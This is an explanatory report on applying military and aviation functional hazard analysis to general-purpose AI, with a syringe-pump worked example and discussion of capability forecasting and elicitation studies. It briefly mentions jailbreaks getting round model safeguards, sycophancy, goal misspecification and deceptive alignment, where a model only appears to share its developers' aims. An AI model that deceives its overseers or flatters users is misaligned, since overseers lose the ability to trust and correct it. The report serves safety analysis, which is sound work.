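# Deciding which functions of a general-purpose AI system are safety-significant

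## How safety engineers decide which functions matter

A safety-significant function is one whose failure or incorrect operation could cause harm. Engineers who design aircraft, weapons or medical devices list the system's functions, mark the ones that could hurt someone, and analyze and test those most thoroughly.

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) does not come with such a list. The term covers models, and systems built on them, that can do many distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained them for. The developers of a chatbot built on a large language model, for example, discover many of its abilities after training, and its users decide what it is for. Someone therefore has to work out what the system's functions are before anyone can ask which of them are safety-significant. The older procedure, developed for machines that people design part by part, shows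 what a usable list contains and what engineers must already know to write one.

### Hazards, mishaps and severity

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), known to engineers as MIL-STD-882E, sets out a full version of the procedure and defines its terms. A hazard is a real or potential condition that could lead to a mishap. A mishap is an event or series of events that causes "unintentional" death, injury, work-related illness, damage to or loss of equipment or other property, or harm to the environment. For example, worn insulation on a cable is a hazard that could lead to an electric shock, which is a mishap. The word "unintentional" excludes harm that someone causes on purpose with a machine that is working properly.

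The Department sorts mishaps into four severity classes. Meeting any one of the criteria in a row is enough.

| Class | Harm to people | Harm to the environment | Monetary loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible and significant | $10 million or more |
| 2. Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injury or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible and significant | $1 million to under $10 million |
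| 3. Marginal | Injury or illness that costs one or more work days | Reversible and moderate | $100,000 to under $1 million |
| 4. Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal | Under $100,000 |

Engineers label each function by the class of mishap it could cause. A function is safety-critical if its failure to operate, or its incorrect operation, will directly result in a catastrophic or critical mishap. It is safety-related if the consequence is marginal or negligible. "Safety-significant" covers both groups, so a function that could at worst bruise an operator is still safety-significant, though it will get far less attention than one that could kill.

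The word "directly" could exclude alarms and other protective functions, since a smoke detector that fails to sound does not cause the fire. The Department partly addresses this with a separate definition of safety-critical items, which includes hardware and software that engineers install to mitigate a serious hazard. NASA covers protective functions in its main test. Under *SWE-205*, a requirement in NASA's software engineering handbook, software is safety-critical if it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage afterwards, or detects a potentially hazardous state and corrects it. Most analysts need the broader reading, in which a function is safety-critical if its failure could directly or indirectly cause harm in the two highest classes.

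### Functional hazard analysis

Engineers use functional hazard analysis to list the functions in a design and mark the safety-significant ones. The Department added it to the standard in 2012 as Task 208. *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018), a guide from the Joint Services Software Safety Authorities for the military's buyers and their contractors, gives detailed instructions for carrying it out. The guide distinguishes it from the civil aviation analysis of the same name, which serves mainly to find hazards by thinking about functions. A primary purpose of the military analysis is to identify everything the system does, establish which functions are safety-significant and run in software, and locate them in the design.

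The analyst starts by breaking the system down into subsystems and major components. Early in a project, before anyone has allocated functions to particular hardware, the analyst breaks it down by function alone.

The analyst next describes each function and each interface through which components pass things to one another. The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' guide asks for one list of the functions documented in the specification and another of those the analyst thinks the system can or should perform. The analyst reconciles the two, then searches the hardware literature for "hidden" functions that appear on neither list. These are most likely to be found in off-the-shelf parts, which are built for many customers and do more than the project needs. The guide also recommends listing functions that the system should never perform. Designers must then show that the system cannot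 perform them, or that interlocks prevent it from performing them when that would be dangerous.

With the functions on paper, the analyst imagines each one going wrong in four ways:

- it does not happen when it should;
- it happens, but with a degraded, partial or unexpected result;
- it happens out of sequence;
- it happens at the wrong time, too early or too late.

The consequences usually differ between cases, so the analyst records each case separately. For example, opening a valve may be harmless at one moment but lethal ten seconds earlier. Task 208 requires the analyst to trace the chain of consequences from the next effect to the final mishap.

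Engineers then assign each consequence a severity class, and the function takes the class of its worst consequence. Task 208 also calls for a probability estimate, but the Joint Services authorities leave the probability column out of their basic worksheet and add it only when a programme specifies it. Without that column, a function gets the same class whether its worst consequence is rare or frequent.

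The analyst must also identify whether hardware, software, or a person at a control carries out the function. For software, the analyst maps the function to the individual module of code, so that an engineer who later investigates a hazard knows which part of the program to examine. The analysis ends with requirements for the designers, such as a means of detecting, isolating, announcing or recovering from a fault. The contractor has to update the analysis whenever the system's design or operation changes.

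### How much work a software function deserves

For a mechanical part, engineers can often estimate the chance of failure from records of similar parts. The Department of Defense does not accept that method for software. Programs are mostly specific to one application, and nobody can derive the probability that a single software function will fail from historical data. The Department therefore combines the severity of the possible mishap with the degree of control that the software exercises. It recognises five software control categories:

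1. **Autonomous.** The software controls potentially hazardous hardware, and no planned, safe means exists to detect a fault and step in before the mishap.
2. **Semi-autonomous.** The software controls the hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. Software that displays a warning on which an operator must act at once also belongs here.
3. **Redundant fault-tolerant.** The software issues commands that a person or another controller has to complete, or supplies information for critical decisions, and in both cases several independent mechanisms guard against each hazardous condition.
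4. **Influential.** The software supplies information that an operator uses in making decisions, but avoiding a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it.
5. **No safety impact.** The software controls nothing hazardous and carries no safety-significant information.

Severity and control category together give a number from 1 to 5, the software criticality index:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
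|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is how much analysis and testing the function must receive. At index 1, engineers analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety testing. At index 2 they may skip the code analysis, and at index 3 they may also skip the design analysis. At index 4 they only have to do safety-specific testing, and at index 5 they don't have to do anything further.

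The matrix sets the minimum amount of work that engineers must do before they can assess the risk. The Department warns that the matrix does not itself assess risk, although it looks like a risk table. A programme that skips the work must record the resulting lack of knowledge as a risk, rated high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. The programme manager then either pays for the missing analysis or prepares a formal case for accepting the risk.

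Practice has often fallen short of this. In *Software Safety Functionality Hazard Assessment*, a talk to defence engineers, Whitford (2015) described programmes that worked out the index, tagged some software requirements as "safety", tested those, and did nothing more. Whitford judged that this gives at best the evidence for index 3, even where the function had scored 1 or 2. Whitford proposed looking inside each function for the points where the software makes a dangerous decision, such as whether it is safe to fire or whether an aircraft is friendly, and focusing the analysis on them.

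### A syringe pump, function by function

A syringe pump is a bedside device that slowly pushes a syringe's plunger to give a patient a drug at a steady rate. Suppose a manufacturer designs one to give morphine after surgery, on wards where nurses visit regularly. The hospital keeps the military severity classes, although it should replace the criterion about lost work days, which makes little sense for patients. The standard allows such changes if the proper authority approves them.

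The analyst breaks the pump down into a keypad and screen, a control program, a motor, a clamp that holds the plunger, a pressure sensor, an alarm and a memory. The central function is to drive the plunger at the set rate. If this function is lost, the patient is in pain until a nurse notices. If it is degraded and the motor runs slowly, the result is much the same. If the motor runs fast, the patient receives too much morphine and may stop breathing. Mistiming can be just as bad, for instance if the pump gives two extra doses close together when the doctor meant them to be hours apart. These failures could plausibly fall into three of the four severity classes. The worst of the three is catastrophic, so the function is safety-critical.

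Software commands the pump's motor. If nothing else can stop the motor, the software is in control category 1 and its criticality index is also 1. Adding an independent electronic cut-off that halts the motor when the plunger moves too fast would make the pump safer and move the software to category 2. The index would stay at 1, however, because the matrix gives categories 1 and 2 the same index where someone could die. To lower the criticality to index 2, the designers would have to reach category 3, with a nurse or a second controller completing each command and several independent safeguards as backup.

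The clamp is purely mechanical, so it has no software control category, but if it slips, the syringe can empty under its own weight. Entering the prescribed rate is a human function, with the keypad as its interface, and a misplaced decimal point multiplies the dose by ten. The blocked-line alarm is easy to underrate. A blocked line stops the patient's morphine, but it also causes pressure to build up, which can release a large dose when the blockage clears.

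The pump's memory of past doses can affect safety because a doctor who consults it before prescribing more may give too much if an entry is missing. Category 4 seems right, since the pump only informs the decision, and the index is 3. A stricter analyst could classify the record as information for a critical decision, require redundant checks, and arrive at category 3 and index 2.

| Function | Worst failure | Severity | Carried out by | Control category | Criticality index |
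|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive the plunger at the set rate | Too fast: overdose | Catastrophic | Software and motor, with cut-off | 2 | 1 |
| Sound the blocked-line alarm | Silence, then a sudden large dose | Catastrophic | Software and loudspeaker | 2 | 1 |
| Hold the plunger | Slips: syringe empties | Catastrophic | Hardware | n/a | n/a |
| Enter the prescribed rate | Tenfold error | Catastrophic | Nurse at keypad | n/a | n/a |
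| Store past doses | Missing entry: doctor prescribes too much | Catastrophic | Software | 4 | 3 |
| Estimate time until empty | Late refill: gap in pain relief | Marginal | Software | 4 | 4 |
| Show the hospital's logo | None | None | Software | 5 | 5 |

### What the analyst has to know beforehand

Filling in the table requires knowledge of the design. Task 208 directs the contractor to analyse the functions of a proposed design, and nearly every step uses that design, whether to break the system into components, identify the interfaces, or find the module of code that carries out each function. An analyst who could not look inside the pump, or who looked and found nothing that corresponded to "sound the alarm", could not complete the mapping.

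The method also depends on having a finite list of functions. A syringe pump has perhaps a few dozen, and someone included each one deliberately, even those hidden in a bought-in chip. The instruction to write down everything the system "can or should do" is demanding for such a device, but a careful team can complete the list and a reviewer can check it.

Above all, these ratings depend on a stated use and a stated environment. The Department of Defense includes both in its definition of a system, which exists to perform "a designated function within a stated environment with specified results". Suppose an intensive care unit borrows the pump to give noradrenaline, a drug that maintains a failing patient's blood pressure. A gap in the supply can now kill within minutes. The severity rating for the estimate of time until empty goes from marginal to catastrophic, and because the nurse must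 act on the estimate immediately, its control category goes from 4 to 2. The index changes from 4 to 1 without any change to the pump. The manufacturer could have foreseen this use and could forbid it in the manual. But when people buy a product because they can use it for almost anything, its manufacturer has no such short list of uses to foresee.

### The standard and machine learning

Revision E is still the current version of the standard. The Department amended it on 27 September 2023 with Change 1. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists the changes: a definition of civilian harm, references to the Department's plan for reducing it, and small edits to clarify and update the text. None of the listed changes concerns AI, and the words "artificial intelligence" do not appear in the mandatory sections of the 2012 text or in Task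 208. The category "autonomous" refers to how much control software has, so a ten-line timer can qualify.

Revision F has been under discussion for some years. In *MIL-STD-882E*, an October 2024 presentation for the Department, DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. They said the Air Force would prepare revision F in stages if the working group recommended it and the Defense Standardization Council approved. In June 2026, GlobalSpec's commercial catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), still listed Change 1 as the active and most current version. The Department has meanwhile approached AI through training. In another presentation from October 2024, DeLuca and Vega (2024) listed two courses in AI system safety engineering.

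Navy engineers had already tried the existing procedure on machine learning, which trains a program on data instead of having a programmer write its rules. *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021) applies the procedure to an invented system of two robots that carry hazardous packages to one particular person. Satellite navigation guides each robot most of the way, and a neural network that recognises images takes over the steering near the destination. Handing a package to the wrong person counts as a catastrophic mishap.

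Nagy and Sivapragasam described the difficulty of applying the required level of rigour to trained networks. A catastrophic function in control category 1 or 2 has a criticality index of 1, which requires analysis of the code, but established methods of code analysis reveal little about a trained network. Testing every possible input would take impractically long even for small networks. They concluded that engineers would probably find it impossible to complete the required work, and recommended lowering the software's autonomy until it reached category 3. This only partly helps, because a catastrophic function in category 3 still has an index of 2, which requires analysis of the design. They listed as an open question what such an analysis means when the developer has little understanding of how the network works. They also found in 2021 that no guidance existed for safety analysis of machine-learning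 functions.

Their robots still had a list of functions. Everybody on the project knew the network was meant to steer towards the right recipient, so the analyst could ask what would happen if it steered towards the wrong one. Machine learning by itself prevents engineers from completing the later steps of the procedure, where they look inside the software, but general-purpose AI causes trouble earlier, at the second step, where they write down what the software is for.

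### Three ways to build the missing list

Suppose a hospital pharmacist pastes a prescription into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether the dose is safe. This example involves capabilities, a function, a use and a hazard, which are easy to confuse. Capabilities are things a model can do under some conditions, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Here, the model can convert units and recall the usual limits for a drug. A function is something the system does for someone in a given setting, such as checking a drug dose on a ward. The use is the purpose the pharmacist has in mind, and a student revising for an examination may use the same capabilities for a different purpose. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as the chatbot passing tenfold overdoses as normal on a ward where nobody checks again.

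The syringe pump's capabilities and functions hardly needed separating, because the designers built each capability to serve one function and the manual stated what the pump was for. A chatbot's capabilities exist before anyone has chosen a function for them. One capability may serve thousands of functions, most of them harmless, and a single function may draw on several capabilities.

Whether a capability leads to an event also depends on the model's propensities and affordances. A propensity is how readily a model shows a behaviour when nobody is trying to bring it out, such as agreeing with a doctor who has made a mistake. An affordance is a tool, permission or connection through which the model can act on the world. Affordances serve much the same purpose as control categories do for conventional software. A chatbot that comments on a dose might belong in category 4, but the same model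 belongs in category 1 if it has permission to set the pump's rate with no independent check.

General-purpose AI systems lack a list of safety-significant functions, and researchers, companies and regulators have approached this problem in three ways. In capability elicitation, testers use prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's best performance on a task, and they count dangerous abilities as the functions that matter. In use-case enumeration, they list the purposes a system serves or is allowed to serve and judge the risk of each. In a hazard-driven approach, analysts start with the harms they want to prevent and work back to the system actions that could cause them, sometimes using Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). This approach can identify such actions even when the system works exactly as its makers intended.

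## Can a general-purpose model's functions be listed before it is used?

The manufacturer of a syringe pump can list all of the pump's functions before the first one ships. If the developer of a general-purpose model could do the same, nobody would need special tests or usage records to find the safety-significant functions. Several groups of safety engineers have argued that developers cannot, though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

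### No specification to read from

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examine why the safety cases used in aviation and nuclear power transfer so badly to AI in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Engineers in those industries design to a precise specification, which they can search systematically for hazards. Developers of a large language model specify little more than a training objective, such as predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. They don't write requirements for abilities such as translating Portuguese or checking drug doses. These abilities arise during training, and developers discover them afterwards.

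It is also hard to say what counts as a failure without a specification. *Assurance of AI Systems* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the standard terminology, in which a system fails when it departs from behaviour that someone has explicitly specified or implicitly expects. A general-purpose model has only the expectations to meet, and these vary from user to user. For example, a pharmacist would consider it a failure if a chatbot rounded 0.125 milligrams to 0.1, but someone who asked for round numbers may be satisfied.

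Even a list compiled by testing may become outdated if the model changes. The syringe pump's manufacturer knows when the pump's design changes, but Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build applications on a model that another company owns and can update without telling them.

The lack of a behavioural specification does not by itself prevent people from listing a model's functions. Every neural network lacks one in this sense, even the one in Nagy and Sivapragasam's delivery robots, whose functions everybody knew. A general-purpose model also lacks an assigned task, as *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) explains. To build a narrow tool, such as one that matches faces for the police, someone must decide what it is for, collect examples of correct answers and train the model to get closer to them. People skip that work with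 a general-purpose model. The model that drafts an officer's email can also summarise a witness statement, and the new application requires only a prompt.

A hospital that builds a dose-checking tool on a general-purpose model can assign the model a function by writing a specification for the tool, then run a functional hazard analysis on that specification. Bloomfield and Rushby note a precedent in how engineers have long handled commercial off-the-shelf software, and "software of uncertain pedigree", inside critical systems. Engineers trust such a component as little as possible and put simpler, well-understood guards around it. A guard on the dose checker might reject any dose above the pharmacy's limit, however the model arrived at it.

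A guard only works once somebody has chosen a use, because it needs a clear safety requirement to recognise an error. Relins and Birks add that tailored packaging can make a tool look narrow when the model inside still has an unlimited range of tasks and open-ended output. The missing specification therefore prevents the model's developer from listing its functions, and makes that job harder, but not impossible, for the hospital.

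### The same model in different settings

Even if a developer could obtain a complete account of what a model can do, it still could not rate the severity of the model's failures. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains why by distinguishing two kinds of safety work. In downstream safety, the traditional kind, engineers assess a system in the place where people will use it. In upstream safety, developers of advanced models assess a model's general capabilities, such as its ability to help someone make a weapon, before anyone has chosen an application.

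The main example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply and make its control software highly reliable. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably the maintenance staff. The most important protection may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone starts work on it, and to switch it on again from a safe distance. For the same robot, "grip an object" would therefore rank above "accept a shutdown command" in the care home and below it in the factory.

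Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) make the more general point in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a system's hazards are in its environment. For this reason, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies only aircraft, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the engineering of a critical system into eight steps. The first five are to describe the environment, state what the system must do in it, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, and check that those requirements deal with all the hazards. Machine learning in general makes the later steps of specifying and verifying the internals difficult. A foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that others build on, makes the first five difficult as well, because its developer does not know the application. Those early steps deserve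 the most attention. By Bloomfield and Rushby's account, accidents of modern aircraft have come from requirements that failed to cover a hazard, and none has come from a failure to verify that the system met its requirements. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, did not deal with the consequences of a single faulty sensor.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, includes a procedure that seems to suit this problem. It allows a supplier to analyse a "safety element out of context", a component whose final vehicle is still unknown. The supplier makes assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever installs the component has to check that they hold. A model developer could in principle do the same, for example by assuming that a person will review every answer about medication.

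McDermid and colleagues doubt that the procedure is as convenient as it sounds, because one of them had tried to help with such a case. The component was a flat electric motor for cars, with a single purpose and about four plausible layouts. A car maker might fit one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, one on the rear axle alone, or one at each rear wheel. The same fault has different effects in each layout. For instance, if a motor at one wheel stops, the car may pull to the side, but if a single axle motor stops, the car simply loses drive. The analyst had to work through all the layouts, which was more complicated than analysing one actual car.

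The argument from context is the strongest argument against an advance list, since it would hold even if developers understood their models perfectly. McDermid and colleagues suggest that model developers could still supply classes of deviation, which are general ways in which a model goes wrong, and let downstream engineers work out what each would mean in their own setting. One such class is distributional shift, where a model is used in conditions unlike those in its training data. An engineer working on a self-driving car would ask whether the shift from French to German roads could produce an unsafe path and, more specifically, whether the two countries' signs differ in meaning or size.

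McDermid and colleagues call their proposal speculative, although chemical engineers already work this way when they examine the flow through a pipe, using prompts such as "omission", "too much" and "other than". The prompts work there because a pipe has a narrow purpose, so everyone can say what the flow should be. For a general-purpose model, someone would first have to say what the model was supposed to do.

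Even the numbers that upstream testers produce are hard to interpret without knowing how the model will be used. Traditional engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, while evaluations of language models have found that tens of per cent of "jailbreaks", or attempts to get round a model's safeguards, succeed. McDermid and colleagues say that whether such a model is acceptable depends on what people use it for.

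### Harm without failure

Functional hazard analysis is used to identify how a function could go wrong. The method assumes that a function is safe if it works correctly, but engineers found this assumption unreliable well before language models appeared. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that many of the worst accidents involve components that all worked correctly but interacted in a way nobody had anticipated. They cite Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447 as accidents that happened wholly or partly for this reason.

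The car industry calls this problem "safety of the intended functionality" and has a standard for it, ISO 21448. The standard is mainly concerned with whether a system is safe when it operates as intended. For example, an automatic braking system whose camera, software and brakes all work perfectly might still classify a person in a reflective costume crossing at dusk as a road sign, and fail to brake, because its designers never considered that situation. Engineers can address this by looking for such situations in advance, then improving the function or narrowing the conditions in which the car may use it. McDermid and colleagues describe the standard as setting out the need to reduce uncertainty about a complex environment that engineers can only partly know.

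Much of the trouble with chatbots occurs without any malfunction. A chatbot that agrees with a doctor's mistaken dose may be doing what its training rewarded, which was to be agreeable, but that behaviour is inadequate for a hospital ward. An analyst who examines the safety of the intended functionality will catch this case, while one who looks only for malfunctions could miss it. McDermid and colleagues think upstream safety work already resembles analysis of the intended functionality, since it concentrates on what a model does when it works.

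The comparison with the car is limited in two ways. The car's engineers begin with a specific intended function, such as braking for obstacles, and can ask where it falls short, but "respond helpfully to whatever the user writes" is too broad to examine that way. Some harm also comes from users who intend it. A model that writes a persuasive fraudulent email on request has followed the instruction well, and improving its performance would increase the harm.

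The US military standard seems to exclude this last case, because it defines a mishap as something unintentional. Bloomfield and Rushby, however, take safety to cover any unintended consequence that harms the system's environment, whether it begins with "rogue users" or with a fault inside the model. This is consistent if "unintended" means unintended by the people who build and operate the system, not by the user. The hospital that runs the chatbot does not intend fraud, so the fraudulent email counts as an unintended consequence.

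That reading lets the old definitions cover deliberate misuse, but it makes the analysis longer. The analyst must ask who might want each function to succeed, as well as how it could fail.

### Abilities that are dangerous almost anywhere

Model developers can reasonably reply to the argument from context that some abilities are dangerous in almost any setting. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen could cause very great harm, whether it was meant for hospitals or for homework. The developer can therefore mark that ability as safety-critical straight away. Several companies have set capability thresholds for abilities of this kind.

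The reply is stronger when people use a general-purpose model directly. McDermid and colleagues distinguish this from the use of applications that someone builds on such a model. A firm that builds a voyage planner for ships employs engineers who can analyse it, and a maritime authority can inspect their work. When a member of the public types a question into a chatbot, no downstream engineer is involved, so nobody will analyse the danger unless someone does so upstream.

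Traditional engineering also has a category for such dangers, called "particular risks", where one failure can have consequences far beyond its own part of the system. The standard example is an aircraft engine that bursts and throws out fragments, which may cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at the same time. McDermid and colleagues would put the developers' chosen capabilities in this category, but they maintain that nobody can assess a capability's benefit or risk outside its application. For example, a model that can acquire computers to run more copies of itself might cause many kinds of harm, or it might use them to search for signs of cancer or to produce pictures of cats.

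The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because an analyst who declares an ability dangerous anywhere is still assuming a context, namely the worst one, in which at least one user is malicious and can reach the ability. That assumption is accurate for a chatbot open to the public, but it may be false for a hospital tool that uses the same model and accepts only a drug name and a number. Declaring an ability dangerous anywhere is therefore justified when its harm spreads well beyond the user and a malicious person can easily reach it. This reasoning does not cover dose checking, which is harmless when a student does it for revision but potentially lethal on a ward.

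Relins and Birks hold that certain properties of a model carry over into every system built on it, such as bias learned from the training data and a tendency to produce fluent but unreliable justifications. A developer could list these weaknesses once for everyone who builds on the model. But the list would have no severity ratings, because Relins and Birks also say that behaviour that is benign in one deployment may be harmful in another.

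Somebody also has to choose the worst cases. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible to assume hostile environments and catastrophic consequences when the real application is unknown, and they think governments and companies did this in their commitments at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They complain that nobody explained how these hazards and applications were chosen. Other well-known studies had looked at healthcare, law and education and found quite different hazards, such as unfairness and economic harm.

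In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan make the same complaint about the safety cases that researchers have proposed for the most advanced models. Feakins and Habli work at York, as do McDermid and Jia, and approach the subject from traditional safety engineering. They object that the proposals differ over what counts as a hazard. An influential 2024 framework by Clymer and colleagues covers only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Buhl and colleagues take a broader view that includes help with making weapons. Some definitions leave out sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although it can cause psychological harm and amplify bias.

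Feakins and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with goal misspecification, where developers train a system towards a goal that differs from the one they wanted. Engineers recognise this as a hazard. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with this problem becomes hazardous only when the damage reaches billions of dollars, or when somebody can foresee a certain number of deaths, and who decides.

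The military standard would avoid this puzzle because it keeps modest hazards on the list, in lower severity classes, whereas the proposals that Feakins and colleagues criticise use severity to decide what goes on the list.

Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers kept their lists narrow deliberately, leaving out lesser harms to concentrate on specific hazards. That is reasonable when experts are few and society might not get a chance to learn from the first accident. It justifies giving catastrophes priority, but it does not explain why a list includes one catastrophe and omits another. Feakins and colleagues have not solved that problem either. They built their worked example from the existing proposals, and it covers two hazardous events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its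 developers' aims. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a systematic and open assessment of hazards across a wide range of possible applications, which would at least make the choice of hazards visible.

### Forecasting which abilities a new model will have

Once someone has chosen which abilities to worry about, a developer would like to know which of them the next model will have. Researchers first argued over whether this could be predicted. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. On some arithmetic problems, for example, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then scores rose sharply.

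*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that sudden jumps in a model's measured ability often come from how researchers score the test. If a model gets each token right with probability *p* and errors are independent, its chance of getting an entire *L*-token answer right is about *p* to the power *L*. For a ten-token answer, a rise in *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95 takes the chance of a perfect answer from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. A test that accepts only perfect answers therefore shows almost no ability and then a leap, even if accuracy per token improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, many of the leaps became smooth curves.

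"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" showed that sudden jumps in a model's scores need not reflect sudden changes inside the model. For hazard analysis, though, the relevant score is often all-or-nothing, with no credit for a partly correct answer. A prescription with nine out of ten characters right may still be a tenfold overdose. A forecaster who wants to know when a model will become reliable at checking doses therefore has to predict the jump in that score as well as the gradual improvement behind it.

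Later researchers tried to predict benchmark scores in two steps. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) compares this approach with a direct forecast, which predicts a benchmark score from a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it. In the two-step version, the forecaster uses the date or the computation to predict a general measure of capability, such as a chess-style rating. An S-shaped curve then converts that measure into a benchmark score, allowing for slow progress at first, then rapid progress, then a levelling off. Fitting the curve requires an existing benchmark and scores from models already tested on it, so forecasters cannot use this method for an ability that has no test.

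General measures have followed fairly regular trends, with breaks. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in one index, and the best score has risen in a straight line since the first reasoning models in September 2024, by 14 points a year. Models without extended reasoning improved by only 6 points a year. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, a separate Epoch AI analysis, tested how well different curves predicted held-back data. Progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, and two separate straight lines predicted those three measures best. Forecasters can do well while a trend continues, but it is difficult to foresee the change of method that starts a new one.

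In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that AI companies track a more basic measure, how well their models predict text. Pachocki is the chief scientist of OpenAI. The measure, called loss or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text.

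Pachocki linked levels of loss to capabilities. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI measured about 0.91 for GPT-4 and found that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expected further "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but did not name them. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Pachocki also recognised this weakness. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists "detachment from actionable evaluations" among the four challenges that Pachocki's post concedes.

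Loss itself has not been easy to extrapolate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, answered Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss helps researchers to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers and so teach it to write code or solve scientific problems. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the comparison Kaplan drew between OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's own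 version of the Epoch index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

Three models with almost the same loss differ by up to 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress at the recent rate. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was less capable. The link between loss and capability can be even weaker on single tasks, and Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) warn that two models with nearly identical loss may behave very differently.

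According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss usually indicates the least a model can do, but not the most. A safety analyst needs to know the most, because leaving a dangerous ability off the list requires grounds to believe that the model lacks it. A good loss figure can only suggest that the model is at least as capable as some earlier one. A developer can use forecasts to estimate how strong the next model will be and when to prepare for it. But the developer has to train and test that model to learn whether it can help make a pathogen or will detect a tenfold overdose.

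## Experiments on drawing out a model's capabilities

Once a model exists, testers can check directly for an ability that worries them. A model rarely performs at its best in response to a plain request, so testers run an elicitation study. They choose a task that represents the ability and measure how well the model does it. Then they improve the prompts and tools, allow more attempts, and train the model further until the score stops rising.

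### How an elicitation study works

Suppose a government worries that a model could break into company networks. Testers can't let it attack a real company, so they build a simulated network and count how many steps of an attack the model completes. They run the model with a simple prompt to get a baseline, then change the set-up and measure again. The score is useful only if success in the simulation predicts success against a real company.

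The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models in this way. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques for raising a model's score:

- writing prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break the task into parts;
- giving it tools, such as a command line or access to the internet;
- generating several answers and picking the best;
- running it inside an agent scaffold, a program that calls the model repeatedly and guides it through a long task;
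- having several copies of the model criticise or debate one another's work.

Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. They may need a version without safeguards too, because they cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have done the task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports some biology tests on such a version, which the company calls "helpful-only".

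Extra attempts can raise a score a great deal. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *k* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*) to the power *k*. A model that succeeds one time in ten will therefore succeed at least once in 65% of sets of ten attempts, and in more than 99% of sets of fifty. An attacker benefits from this because it is obvious when a break-in has worked, whereas a pharmacist who gets ten different answers about a dose doesn't know which to believe.

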